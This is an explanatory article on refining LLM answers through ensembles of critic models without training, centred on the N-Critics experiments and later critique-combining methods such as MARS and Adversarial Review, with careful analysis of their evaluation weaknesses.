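# Ensembles of LLM critics: refining a model's answers through repeated feedback without training

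## What is an ensemble-of-critics loop?

An ensemble-of-critics loop improves a large language model's answer without retraining any models. One model writes a draft, and two or more models read it and report its faults. A model, usually the one that wrote the draft, then receives the original question, the draft and the reports, and writes a new version. The cycle can be repeated on that version. Any improvement comes from running the models more times on the same question.

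Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and the first model answers, "The Moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it. A full cycle takes about 29.5 days." One critic writes that the cause is wrong, since the Earth's shadow reaches the Moon only during a lunar eclipse, and that phases depend on how much of the sunlit half faces us. A second critic misses this error but writes that the answer doesn't explain what a new moon or a full moon is. With both comments in its input, the first model writes, "The Sun lights one half of the Moon at a time. As the Moon circles the Earth, we see more or less of that half, from none of it at new moon to all of it at full moon. A full cycle takes about 29.5 days." Each critic caught a problem the other missed, which is the basic reason to use more than one.

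The generator is the model that writes the first draft, and the reviser is the model that rewrites it. A round is one pass of criticism followed by one revision.

### How a critique changes an answer

A language model starts from a text called the prompt and extends it one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, writes the whole process as drawing a text x from a distribution p(x | ctx), where ctx is everything in the model's input, including instructions, the question, earlier drafts and critiques. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and repeated runs give nearly the same answer.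 Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the answers vary.

The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A critique changes only the input. Once the input contains the remark about eclipses, a continuation that blames the Earth's shadow becomes much less probable. This is a case of in-context learning, which Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, define as learning new tasks from examples in the input without any parameter updates. They extend a theoretical result that, in an idealised block of a transformer (the network design behind these models), the context has the same effect as a temporary change to some of the block's weights. Their checks used simple linear regression tasks, which are very different from a paragraph of criticism,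 but the result shows how text can stand in for training. As Gallego points out, the lesson in a critique disappears when the context resets, so the next person to ask about the Moon may again get an answer that blames the Earth's shadow.

A reviser might also improve a draft simply because it gets a second try. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated this effect from that of the feedback on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. They held the drafts and the reviser (Qwen3-8B, a small open model) fixed and varied only the feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 points. Rewriting with no critique added 0.97, a stock critique that fitted any text added 1.01, and critiques written for other drafts added 0.55. A critique of the draft itself added 2.78. Rewriting alone could account for about a third of that gain,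 so most of it came from the content of the feedback.

The critic behind that gain of 2.78 was specially trained for the job. When Kim and colleagues used an off-the-shelf critic instead, the much larger gpt-oss-120B, the gain was 1.49, only half a point more than with no critique. This smaller gain is more relevant to a method meant to avoid training. But it comes from one critic, one round and one weak reviser, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble could gain.

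The reviser matters at least as much as the critic. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones while keeping the reviser the same. A judging model rated the larger critics' feedback higher, but the revised texts gained only 0.02 to 0.15 points more on a ten-point scale. Larger revisers, working from identical critiques, gained 0.31 to 0.56 points more. For one martial-arts story, the smaller critic asked for a rival character and a stronger mentor, and the reviser largely supplied both. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue, but the same reviser carried out only isolated parts of it.

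### What "without supervised training" means

The phrase "ensemble of critics" comes from the title of a 2023 paper, *N-CRITICS*, by Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, who say their method "doesn't require supervised training". Nobody has to collect drafts paired with good critiques or corrected versions, and nobody adjusts a model's weights to fit them.

The critics in a loop "without training" have already learned from a very large body of text, and most have had further training. Vicuna, one of the models that Mousavi and colleagues used, learned from conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. A critic can notice only what this earlier training equipped it to notice. People may also put hand-written examples into the prompt, as Mousavi and colleagues did, which provides human guidance without changing the model's weights.

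Other methods train the critic, including three earlier ones that Mousavi and colleagues list: REFINER, CodeRL and RL4F. A more recent example is Caddie, from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), in which a critic advises an agent (a model that acts in steps, for instance by using software) partway through a task. Its developers freeze the agent and train the critic on whether the task succeeds. Kim and colleagues also train the generator, using revisions that improve on their drafts. These systems use the same cycle of draft, critique and revision as the ensemble loop, but their results are weak evidence of what untrained feedback can achieve.

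*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ensemble loop as "inference refinement", which means improving a model's performance while it answers, without changing its parameters. The paper's definition of self-improvement allows outside critics, as long as no people are involved in the process.

### The loop in notation

Let x be the user's request, G the generator, C₁ to Cₙ the critics and R the reviser. The first draft is

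y₀ = G(x)

In each round, every critic reads the request and the current draft yₜ and returns a critique:

cᵢ = Cᵢ(x, yₜ), for i = 1, …, n

The reviser then produces the next draft from all of it:

yₜ₊₁ = R(x, yₜ, c₁, …, cₙ)

Each capital letter stands for a model and its instructions. Kim and colleagues use typical instructions. They tell the critic to give concise, specific and actionable feedback on the most important problems, and not to rewrite the text. They tell the reviser to write a complete new version that uses the critique as guidance and stays faithful to the original request.

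A stopping rule ends the loop and determines which draft the user gets. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two common conditions for stopping: the loop has reached a preset number of rounds, or the output's quality has stopped changing. The loop can also end when the critics find nothing more to correct. It needs a stopping rule because the three equations don't guarantee that y₁ is better than y₀. The reviser always returns something, and a mistaken critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

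With n critics and T full rounds, the loop makes 1 + T(n + 1) model calls. The Moon example took four calls, and three critics over two rounds would take nine. The later calls are also longer, since the reviser has to read the draft and every critique.

If n = 1 and the same model fills all three roles, the loop is self-refinement. An intermediate case between self-refinement and an ensemble uses one critic from a different model. Microsoft offers a version of this in Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. With its Critique feature, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it. GeekWire's *GPT drafts, Claude critiques* describes Claude as assessing and correcting the draft, which would make it both critic and reviser. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2026), reports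 that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points above Perplexity's rival product on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Because this result compares two companies' whole systems, measuring the critic's contribution would require running Researcher with Critique switched off.

### Voting, scoring panels and debate

Several other procedures also spend extra model calls on one question, and people easily confuse them with the loop. The simplest is majority voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced as self-consistency. One model answers the same question many times at a temperature above zero, and the most common final answer wins:

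ŷ = the answer y that maximises Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] counts one for each sample that gave y. No sample has any access to another, and nobody criticises or revises anything. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples.

Voting works when correct answers match and wrong ones differ from each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer can still win the vote if the errors are spread over many different answers. If one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it. Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other. Forty explanations of the Moon's phases would all be worded differently, so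 none would have a majority. A vote can only return an answer that was in one of the samples, whereas a reviser can write a new one.

A scoring panel is a group of models that grade a text. Its scores can rank several drafts, as in best-of-N, where a model writes N answers and a scorer chooses one. But a grade of six out of ten gives a reviser almost nothing to act on. Kim and colleagues point out that scores can rank responses without showing which aspect failed or what edit would help. Critics in a loop may also give scores, which help decide when to stop, but the reviser works mostly from their written comments.

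Debate is the method closest to the loop. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), every participant answers the question, reads the others' answers and then updates its own. One example is a word problem about the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and the second kept its answer. After one more exchange, both answered 595. Each participant generates, critiques and revises its own answer, and the participants exchange whole solutions, so there is no shared draft or separate critic.

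Du and colleagues also compared debate with related methods. On arithmetic, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote 69.0%, an answer the model had reflected on alone 72.1%, and a debate 81.8%. On grade-school mathematics, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, with margins of error of nearly four points on each figure. But three participants debating over two rounds write six answers, while a vote among the same three needs only three, so part of debate's lead may come from the extra computation.

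Some products use several models without having them exchange feedback or revise their answers. Model Council, another mode of Microsoft's Researcher, gives the same question to GPT and Claude at the same time, keeps both reports in full and adds a summary.

### Where the idea came from

The loop descends from Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. Self-Refine prompts a single model to answer, then to give feedback on its answer, then to improve the answer using that feedback. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model has a record of what it has already tried. Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven tasks, with OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

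They summarised the gains over a single answer as 5 to 40 percentage points, though some individual gains were smaller than 5 points and others larger than 40. With GPT-4, the score for writing a sentence that had to include a long list of given concepts rose from 15.0 to 45.0. The score for making programs run faster rose less, from 27.3 to 36.0. The largest gain was in dialogue, where the share of preferences rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Those two figures add up to 100, as the two sides of a head-to-head comparison do, so the 49-point gain means that the refined reply was preferred about three times in four.

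Math scores barely changed, going from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4 and from 74.8% to 75.0% for ChatGPT, and staying at 64.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but the other two had plenty. Madaan and colleagues attributed the failure to the feedback, since a wrong chain of reasoning can look orderly. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT commented that everything in its own solution looked good, so the feedback identified nothing to change. The single-model loop worked best when a fault was visible on rereading, such as a missing word or a dull reply, and worst when finding the fault was as hard as solving the problem. Later in 2023, Mousavi and colleagues kept the loop but sent each draft for feedback to other models as well as to the one that wrote it.

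## How did N-Critics work, and what did its experiments show?

Mousavi and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise tested N-Critics on toxic language and factual errors, using only open models to write and criticise. They presented the work at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, at one of them under the title *Enhancing Large Language Models with Ensemble of Critics*. The two versions have the same abstract, so they shouldn't count as independent studies.

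### The algorithm

The inputs are a prompt x, a main model M and a list L of other models. M is generator, reviser and one of the critics. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. M writes the first draft, y₀.
2. A counter i starts at 0, and the iteration cap is 4.
3. While i is below 4, the loop repeats steps 4 to 8.
4. T models, taken from L and M, each criticise the current draft yᵢ. Their critiques form a set C.
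5. If C indicates that yᵢ is satisfactory, the algorithm returns yᵢ and ends.
6. Otherwise, it refines the prompt with the critiques to make a new prompt, x′.
7. M answers x′, which gives the next draft, yᵢ₊₁.
8. The counter goes up by one.

Step 5 doesn't specify how to decide whether a draft is satisfactory when one critic approves and another objects. The experiments used simpler checks. One test used a toxicity threshold, and the other checked whether the answer had stopped changing.

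The algorithm also doesn't specify what to return once the counter reaches 4. Presumably the user gets y₄. A very similar algorithm ends that way in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method in which a single model checks its drafts with tools such as a search engine. If N-Critics does the same, the user receives a draft that no critic has read, even when an earlier draft was better.

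### The two prompts

For factual questions, M's first prompt contains a few hand-written examples and the phrase "Let's think step by step". One question was "What was advertised with Eva Herzagovia using the slogan hello boys?" (a misspelling of Eva Herzigová, a fashion model). M answered that the slogan had advertised Eva Herzagovia. Two critics then read the question and the answer. The first replied that the answer should be the product she was promoting, not the woman. The second replied that the correct answer was Wonderbra, since she had appeared in a Wonderbra campaign. M received both comments with an instruction to revisit the question, and answered Wonderbra.

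The first critique identifies the kind of mistake and leaves M to find the product. The second states the answer, so M could get the question right by copying it. When a loop like this improves a score, the improvement may come from better reasoning by M or from facts supplied by another model.

The toxicity prompt uses scores. In one example, M had to continue a sentence about automated phone messages from voices "that don't give a". It wrote "damn about our frustrations or our time" and went on to complain about endless hold music. Two of the four sources of feedback scored the continuation for profanity, at 57% and 45%. A third named profanity without a number, and the fourth gave 25% for toxicity in general. The prompt lists these verdicts one after another, then asks for a "healthier, safer, and more fluent continuation" without insults, profanity, threats and so on.

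In M's new version, the voices don't give a "thought" to our frustrations, and the toxicity score is 0.035. But the text now ends with a statement that every interaction is designed to make customers feel valued. The rewrite has turned a sarcastic complaint into something close to an advertisement, and the toxicity score doesn't measure that change.

In the example, M received both critiques of its draft and a plain instruction to write something non-toxic. Either could have caused the improvement, and an experiment that always supplies both can't separate their effects.

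### The toxicity test

Mousavi and colleagues drew 1,700 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. The generator, Wizard-13B (13 billion parameters), received each opening and wrote its own continuation at temperature 0.7. All 1,700 openings were from the non-toxic part of the collection, so any toxicity in the results came from the model.

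Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, supplied the toxicity scores. It rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Three chatbots, Koala-13B, Vicuna-13B and Wizard-13B itself, also judged the drafts. The loop ended when a draft's overall toxicity fell below 10%, or after four rounds.

Mean toxicity fell by about two thirds, from 0.213 for Wizard-13B's first drafts to 0.068 for the final outputs. Two measures of the share of short word sequences that are unique rose slightly, from 0.937 to 0.944 and from 0.892 to 0.922, so the outputs didn't become more repetitive. Toxicity also fell as the number of rounds and critics grew.

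Mousavi and colleagues add that the improvement levels off beyond four critics, and suggest that the model had by then reached its limit for writing non-toxic text. Their plot covers only zero to four critics, so it can't show what happens beyond four, though the improvement may start to level off before then. The study names only four sources of toxicity feedback, Perspective and the three chatbots.

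#### Why the rival scores don't compare

The results compare N-Critics with ChatGPT (0.325), Gou and colleagues' method (0.173), and several trained systems (0.171 to 0.520). Mousavi and colleagues copied these scores from earlier work because reproducing them would have needed a lot of training and paid access to models. Most of the trained systems used GPT-2, a much older model than Wizard-13B.

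The scores also measure different things. Each score in Gou and colleagues' paper is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of the same opening, averaged over all openings. The N-Critics score is a plain mean over final outputs, so its score on the other measure is unknown. A model whose continuations score 0.9 once in 50 times and 0.05 otherwise would have a mean toxicity of 0.067, almost the same as that of N-Critics. But the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.9 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, so the model's average maximum would be about 0.39, which is worse than ChatGPT's 0.325.

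Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023. The number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. For UDDIA, a detoxification method only a few months old, average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Old scores therefore tend to make older methods look more toxic than they would on the newer scale.

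#### One score in two roles

Comparing Wizard-13B with itself avoids these problems but has another, because the score that ends the loop is almost certainly the one reported in the results. Mousavi and colleagues don't say outright which score has to fall below 10%. But Gou and colleagues used the same threshold and the same cap of four rounds with Perspective's score. Their feedback template, "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", is also nearly the same as the line with 57% in the N-Critics prompt. Perspective's scores therefore seem to have been used to give feedback, end the loop and measure the results.

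A loop like this would lower the reported score even if the critiques were useless. Suppose a model ignores the feedback and writes a new continuation each time, with a 50% chance of scoring below 0.1. With one draft and up to four rewrites, about 97% of its final outputs would score below 0.1.

The loop also favors text that Perspective wrongly scores as harmless. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) use the term "circular evaluation" for setups where one tool both shapes the outputs and grades them, which hides the tool's errors. They report that Perspective often misses hatred that depends on background knowledge, and flags harmless text that uses reclaimed slurs or African-American English. In N-Critics, Perspective could miss a veiled insult, which would then end the loop early and count as a success.

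#### Would a plain instruction have done as well?

The N-Critics experiments lack a control in which the model rewrites its draft without any critique. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later ran such a test on six small models, using 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. In each of four rounds, the model received the same instruction to make its text clear, respectful and non-toxic. Two other classifiers scored the results, but their scores were not used to decide when to stop.

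Toxicity fell in all six models, mostly in the first round. Mistral-7B went from 0.268 to 0.072 after one round and 0.046 after four. Over four rounds, the reductions ranged from 51% to 83%, and N-Critics' 68% is in the middle of that range. A fixed sentence can therefore produce an effect of the same size, though the models, openings and scorers were different, so this doesn't prove that the critics in N-Critics added nothing. Hartmann and colleagues note that one of the two classifiers, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so even this test isn't fully independent of Perspective's definition of toxicity.

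A result from Gou and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When ChatGPT scored its own text without Perspective, average maximum toxicity rose slightly, from 0.325 to 0.339. With Perspective, it fell to 0.173. The results probably differ because a model that rates its own draft as harmless has no reason to rewrite it, whereas Lee and colleagues made their models rewrite every time. Perspective may also have been the most important critic in N-Critics, but Mousavi and colleagues report no run without it.

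There is also evidence that written criticism can work better than a plain instruction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two over five rounds with Mistral-7B on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity was 0.053 at the start, 0.043 with a plain instruction and 0.022 with feedback from an outside model, DeepSeek's chat model. This single critic was probably much stronger than the model it advised, whereas the chatbots in N-Critics were no larger than the model they advised.

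In the 2023 experiment, the loop lowered the Perspective score of a 13B model's text from 0.213 to 0.068 without any extra training. This result doesn't show that the critics caused the drop, or that N-Critics beat the trained systems. Nobody will be able to repeat the test with the original scorer after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service.

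### The factual test

To test N-Critics on factual errors, Mousavi and colleagues drew 400 questions from each of three collections. TriviaQA contains trivia questions. AmbigNQ contains questions that people typed into Google, with several reference answers where the question is ambiguous. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one place. The loop ran for at most three rounds and stopped early if the answer stayed the same through two corrections in a row. Unlike the toxicity threshold, this stopping rule doesn't use the score that measures the final result.

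Llama-70B generated the answers, and the critics were WizardLM-70B and Llama-70B itself. During development, Mousavi and colleagues also tried two smaller critics, Koala-13B and Vicuna-13B, which judged drafts in the toxicity test. These didn't improve the factual answers and sometimes made them worse. They give no figures for this, but it makes sense, because a critic can spot a swear word by reading the text, while it has to know about the Wonderbra campaign to correct the answer about Eva Herzigová.

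The main measure was exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with a reference answer character for character. It rose by 4.87 points on TriviaQA, 2.14 on AmbigNQ and 1.38 on HotpotQA. The first two rows of the table show these results. The other rows come from Gou and colleagues, who tested LLaMA-2-70B, apparently the same generator, on the same three datasets.

| Exact match (%) | TriviaQA | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA |
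|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues: Llama-70B alone | 73.15 | 48.79 | 41.75 |
| Mousavi and colleagues: N-Critics | 78.02 | 50.93 | 43.13 |
| Gou and colleagues: direct answer | 73.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 |
| Gou and colleagues: step-by-step answer | 69.5 | 54.0 | 29.5 |
| Gou and colleagues: self-criticism, no search | 68.5 | 50.0 | 31.0 |
| Gou and colleagues: criticism with web search | 71.0 | 63.0 | 36.5 |

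#### Are the gains larger than chance?

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 400 questions, it is 2.2 percentage points for a score of 73% and 2.5 points for scores near 50%. The gains on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA are smaller than one standard error.

This test is a little too strict, because the same questions appear before and after the loop. The standard error of the gain then depends on how many answers the loop repaired, b, and how many it spoiled, c, and equals √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. On TriviaQA, the gain is 19 or 20 questions. If the loop repaired 30 answers and spoiled 10, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and a gain of five points would be hard to explain by chance. On HotpotQA, the gain is five or six questions. If the loop repaired 15 answers and spoiled 10, the standard error is as large as the gain. Mousavi and colleagues don't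 report b and c, so these counts of repaired and spoiled answers are only examples, but the TriviaQA gain is probably real and the other two could easily be noise.

With 400 questions, each question is worth 0.25 points, so a single run also can't produce scores of 73.15 or 78.02. The scores may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the noise, or the number of questions may have been different, but the paper mentions neither.

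It's also unclear what "Llama-70B alone" means. Mousavi and colleagues label it "vanilla", which is Gou and colleagues' term for answering directly rather than step by step. The N-Critics loop starts from a step-by-step answer, so if the baseline was a direct answer, the comparison mixes the effect of the critics with that of the prompt. In Gou and colleagues' results, switching to step-by-step answers lowered scores by 3.5 points on TriviaQA and raised them by 5 on AmbigNQ, so the comparison could overstate or understate the critics' effect.

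#### The claim to beat rival methods

In the paper's results, N-Critics has the best exact match on all three collections and the best F1 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. F1 gives partial credit for words that overlap with the reference answer. On AmbigNQ, N-Critics has an F1 of 62.54, below the 64.9 of Gou and colleagues' method. The paper's text describes these results with the two metrics swapped, giving N-Critics the best F1 on all three collections and the best exact match on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

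The rivals' scores again came from other base models, and some seem to be mislabelled. Mousavi and colleagues list Gou and colleagues' method with ChatGPT at 50.0 on AmbigNQ and 38.7 on HotpotQA. The February 2024 version of *CRITIC* gives those scores for text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, and reports 62.0 and 40.3 for ChatGPT, though an earlier version may have labelled them differently. With the later figures, N-Critics trails by 11 points on AmbigNQ instead of narrowly leading.

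The Llama results in the table allow a fairer comparison, and they are mixed. N-Critics is well ahead on TriviaQA. On AmbigNQ, web search is 12 points ahead of N-Critics, and even a single step-by-step answer is 3 points ahead. On HotpotQA, N-Critics has the higher final score, but its baseline was already 10 points above Gou and colleagues' direct answers. Differences in the two research groups' prompts and question samples can therefore matter more than any gain from the critics.

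### The comparisons that were missing

N-Critics also did better with more critics. For facts, Mousavi and colleagues tested zero, one and two critics on TriviaQA, and results improved with each added critic and with further rounds. But the two critics were the generator itself and a different model, WizardLM, so the second critic may have helped because it added another opinion or because that opinion was WizardLM's. Gou and colleagues found that when LLaMA-2-70B criticised its own answers without search, it ended up doing worse on TriviaQA and AmbigNQ than it had with step-by-step answers. If the TriviaQA gain is real, then, much of it probably came from WizardLM, perhaps because it supplied answers, as the second critic did with Wonderbra.

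An obvious check would have been to ask WizardLM-70B the 400 questions directly. If it scored 78% alone, the loop would be using extra computation just to pass on its answers. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, explain why such checks matter. When a different model supplies the feedback, an experiment cannot show that a model can correct itself. It can still show whether the final outputs are better than those of other methods, but only if it compares them with strong ones. In their survey of work up to May 2024, they found that researchers often left out such comparisons.

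The baseline also used far less computation. Three rounds with two critics take up to 10 model calls, and Mousavi and colleagues compared the result with a single call. They acknowledge the extra computation as a limitation but ran no equal-compute comparison, such as a majority vote over ten answers from Llama-70B. Such a vote wouldn't necessarily have beaten N-Critics, since voting doesn't always help. When Gou and colleagues used a majority vote over 20 answers from LLaMA-2-70B, exact match rose from 29.5 to 36.0 on HotpotQA but fell slightly on the other two datasets.

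Finally, every language model in the study is a version of Meta's LLaMA, including WizardLM, Koala and Vicuna. Models with a common origin may make the same mistakes, in which case a second critic adds little. Mousavi and colleagues mention shared flaws and their use of mostly English text as limitations. Their results are reasonable evidence that a large critic can help a large generator with trivia questions. Experiments with more critics, and more varied ones, were still needed to test whether several critics are better than one good critic.

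## How are several critiques combined and turned into a new draft?

N-Critics pasted its critics' comments into the next prompt and left the model to interpret them. Later systems give critics stricter instructions about what to write, and many process the critiques before the reviser receives them. Either choice can determine whether a correct criticism leads to a better draft.

### What a critique can contain

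The shortest critiques are scores and verdicts such as "wrong", which don't identify the fault. Free text can describe the fault and suggest a remedy. It helps more when the critic ties each fault to a specific passage, such as a line of code, because the reviser then knows where to edit and what to leave alone. With a checklist, every critic answers the same questions about every draft, which makes critiques easy to compare, but critics may miss faults that the list's author didn't anticipate.

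Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the level of detail in feedback matters. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to difficult questions, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had a second model plant one error in each. In one example, the error was an instruction to import numpy, a software library, when the code needed a different library, pandas. The second model also wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Two revisers then tried to repair the answers, and a judging model checked whether they had corrected the error.

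| Planted errors corrected (%) | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Feedback that something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Feedback on what is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Feedback on how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even a verdict with no explanation helped, because it indicated that there was an error to find. For Qwen3-8B, suggesting a fix helped by 15 points more than describing the error. These are best-case figures, because the feedback came from the model that had planted the error and so didn't have to find it.

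Many systems have critics give several forms of feedback at once. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction* (Özdemir and Oztop, 2026), a critic lists a program's strengths, its problems and instructions for fixing them, then gives a verdict. The reviser works from this feedback, and a verdict of "Correct" ends the loop. The Multi-Agent Review System, introduced in *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), imitates academic peer review. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the draft, states how confident it is and justifies its decision. Reviewers who reject the draft must identify specific errors.

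Confidence scores could help to settle disagreements between critics, but models tend to overstate their confidence. MARS therefore also computes a figure from the probabilities of the tokens in each review:

confidence = exp((1/N) Σₖ log P(tₖ))

where N is the number of tokens in the review and P(tₖ) is the probability that the reviewer gave to the k-th one. The result is near 1 when the model found its own wording highly predictable. This is different from being right, since a model can repeat a common misconception very fluently.

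### Ways to combine critiques

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the draft answers, "Yes. Leap years are divisible by 4, and 1900 is." Two critics both write that the answer should explain why leap years exist. Critic A also correctly writes that 1900 was not a leap year, because a year ending in 00 has to be divisible by 400, but Critic B writes that the answer is correct.

#### Pasting everything in

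If the reviser receives both critiques in full, it has to resolve their disagreement as well as rewrite the answer. A capable model will probably change its answer to no after reading the reminder about the 400 rule. A weaker one may keep the yes, since both the draft and critic B support it. The advantage of pasting in the full critiques is that no criticism is lost.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested this approach on 105 programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The model solved 77% of the problems with no review, 77% with one reviewer, and 75% with the combined comments of two independent reviewers. The standard error of each figure is about four points, so the test shows no benefit from the second reviewer, though it could have missed a small benefit.

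#### Merging duplicates

Both critiques include a request to explain the purpose of leap years, worded differently. An extra model call can merge the two requests and leave the disagreement about 1900 on the list. This shortens the reviser's input and keeps a minor point from looking important just because it appears in both critiques.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) reviews a code change by running the same reviewer several times or running several different models, then uses one more model call to merge the reports. In both versions, the merged reports were better than single ones, mainly because they caught more of the real defects. This result is about the quality of the reports, and a reviser would still have to act on them.

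#### Keeping only repeated faults

A stricter filter drops every comment that only one critic made. In the example, only the request for an explanation remains. The reviser adds a sentence about keeping the calendar in step with the seasons but leaves in the false claim that 1900 was a leap year.

Keeping only the faults that at least two critics report is riskiest when each critic misses many. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed work in a fresh session found about 27% of the known errors. If three independent reviewers each found 27%, together they would find 1 − 0.73³, or 61%, of the errors. Only 3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³, or 18%, would be found by at least two of them, so the filter would pass on fewer real errors than a single reviewer reports. In practice the loss would be smaller, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. But they may also share mistaken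 objections, which would then pass the filter.

A filter can also look more effective than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that in automated code review, deleting doubtful findings can raise the share of remaining findings that are correct, while the number of real faults deleted goes unreported. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the filter helped.

#### A meta-reviewer

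In MARS, a separate model called the meta-reviewer reads the question, the draft and all the reviews, then accepts or rejects the draft. If it rejects the draft, it writes its reasons and suggestions, and the author model revises from those without seeing the original reviews. Wang and colleagues say they chose this design because direct discussion between the reviewers and the author model would use more tokens, and because conflicting or redundant comments could distract the author model from revising.

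For the leap-year draft, a good meta-reviewer would write something like "Change the answer to no, state the rule for years ending in 00, and explain the purpose of leap years." If it followed critic B instead, the reviser would not receive the rule. The meta-reviewer can resolve a conflict that pasting the critiques together leaves open, but its mistakes are harder to recover from.

Combining critiques can also lose detail. In one MARS example, the first of four dogs weighs 10 pounds, the second weighs twice as much, the third weighs a quarter as much as the second, and the fourth weighs 44 times as much as the third. The author correctly worked out that the fourth dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, but then recalculated the first dog's weight as 5/11 of a pound and answered that the fourth weighs 10 pounds. One reviewer pointed to the 5/11. The other wrote only that the calculations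 contained errors, yet gave the same top confidence score of 5. The meta-reviewer suggested correcting the calculations for the last dog, which is vaguer than the first reviewer's comment, although its reasons mentioned the first dog's correct weight. The author then reached the right answer, 220 pounds.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, MARS with GPT-4o-mini in every role answered 48.3% of questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for a single step-by-step answer and 47.5% for debate. The comparison didn't include a version that passed the same reviews straight to the author, so it doesn't show whether the meta-reviewer helped. Qiu and Gill also ran MARS, which solved 82% of their programming problems, seven percentage points more than a setup with two pasted reviews. But MARS had three reviewers and could run a second round, so the gain may not come from the meta-reviewer.

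Two other results suggest that it adds little. Qiu and Gill compared models' review comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers, using the F1 score, which rewards both matching the human comments and avoiding extra ones. MARS scored 0.501, and two reviews pasted together scored 0.503. Özdemir and Oztop tested a 7B coding model on 100 programming problems. Its programs passed 31.1% of the test cases with one critic and one round of revision, and 30.1% with MARS. This difference is smaller than the margins of error, which were more than two points.

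#### A critic that checks the reviewer

Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill's own method, has one model review the draft and another check the review. The two models exchange comments until they agree or reach five exchanges, and then the main model edits the draft. The method solved 87% of the programming problems, the best result in their comparison. But on the 100 code changes, its F1 was 0.457, lower than a single reviewer's 0.495.

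Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer listed a real bug along with several tentative concerns, and the critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. The judging model classed three of the five comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the review left out the bug.

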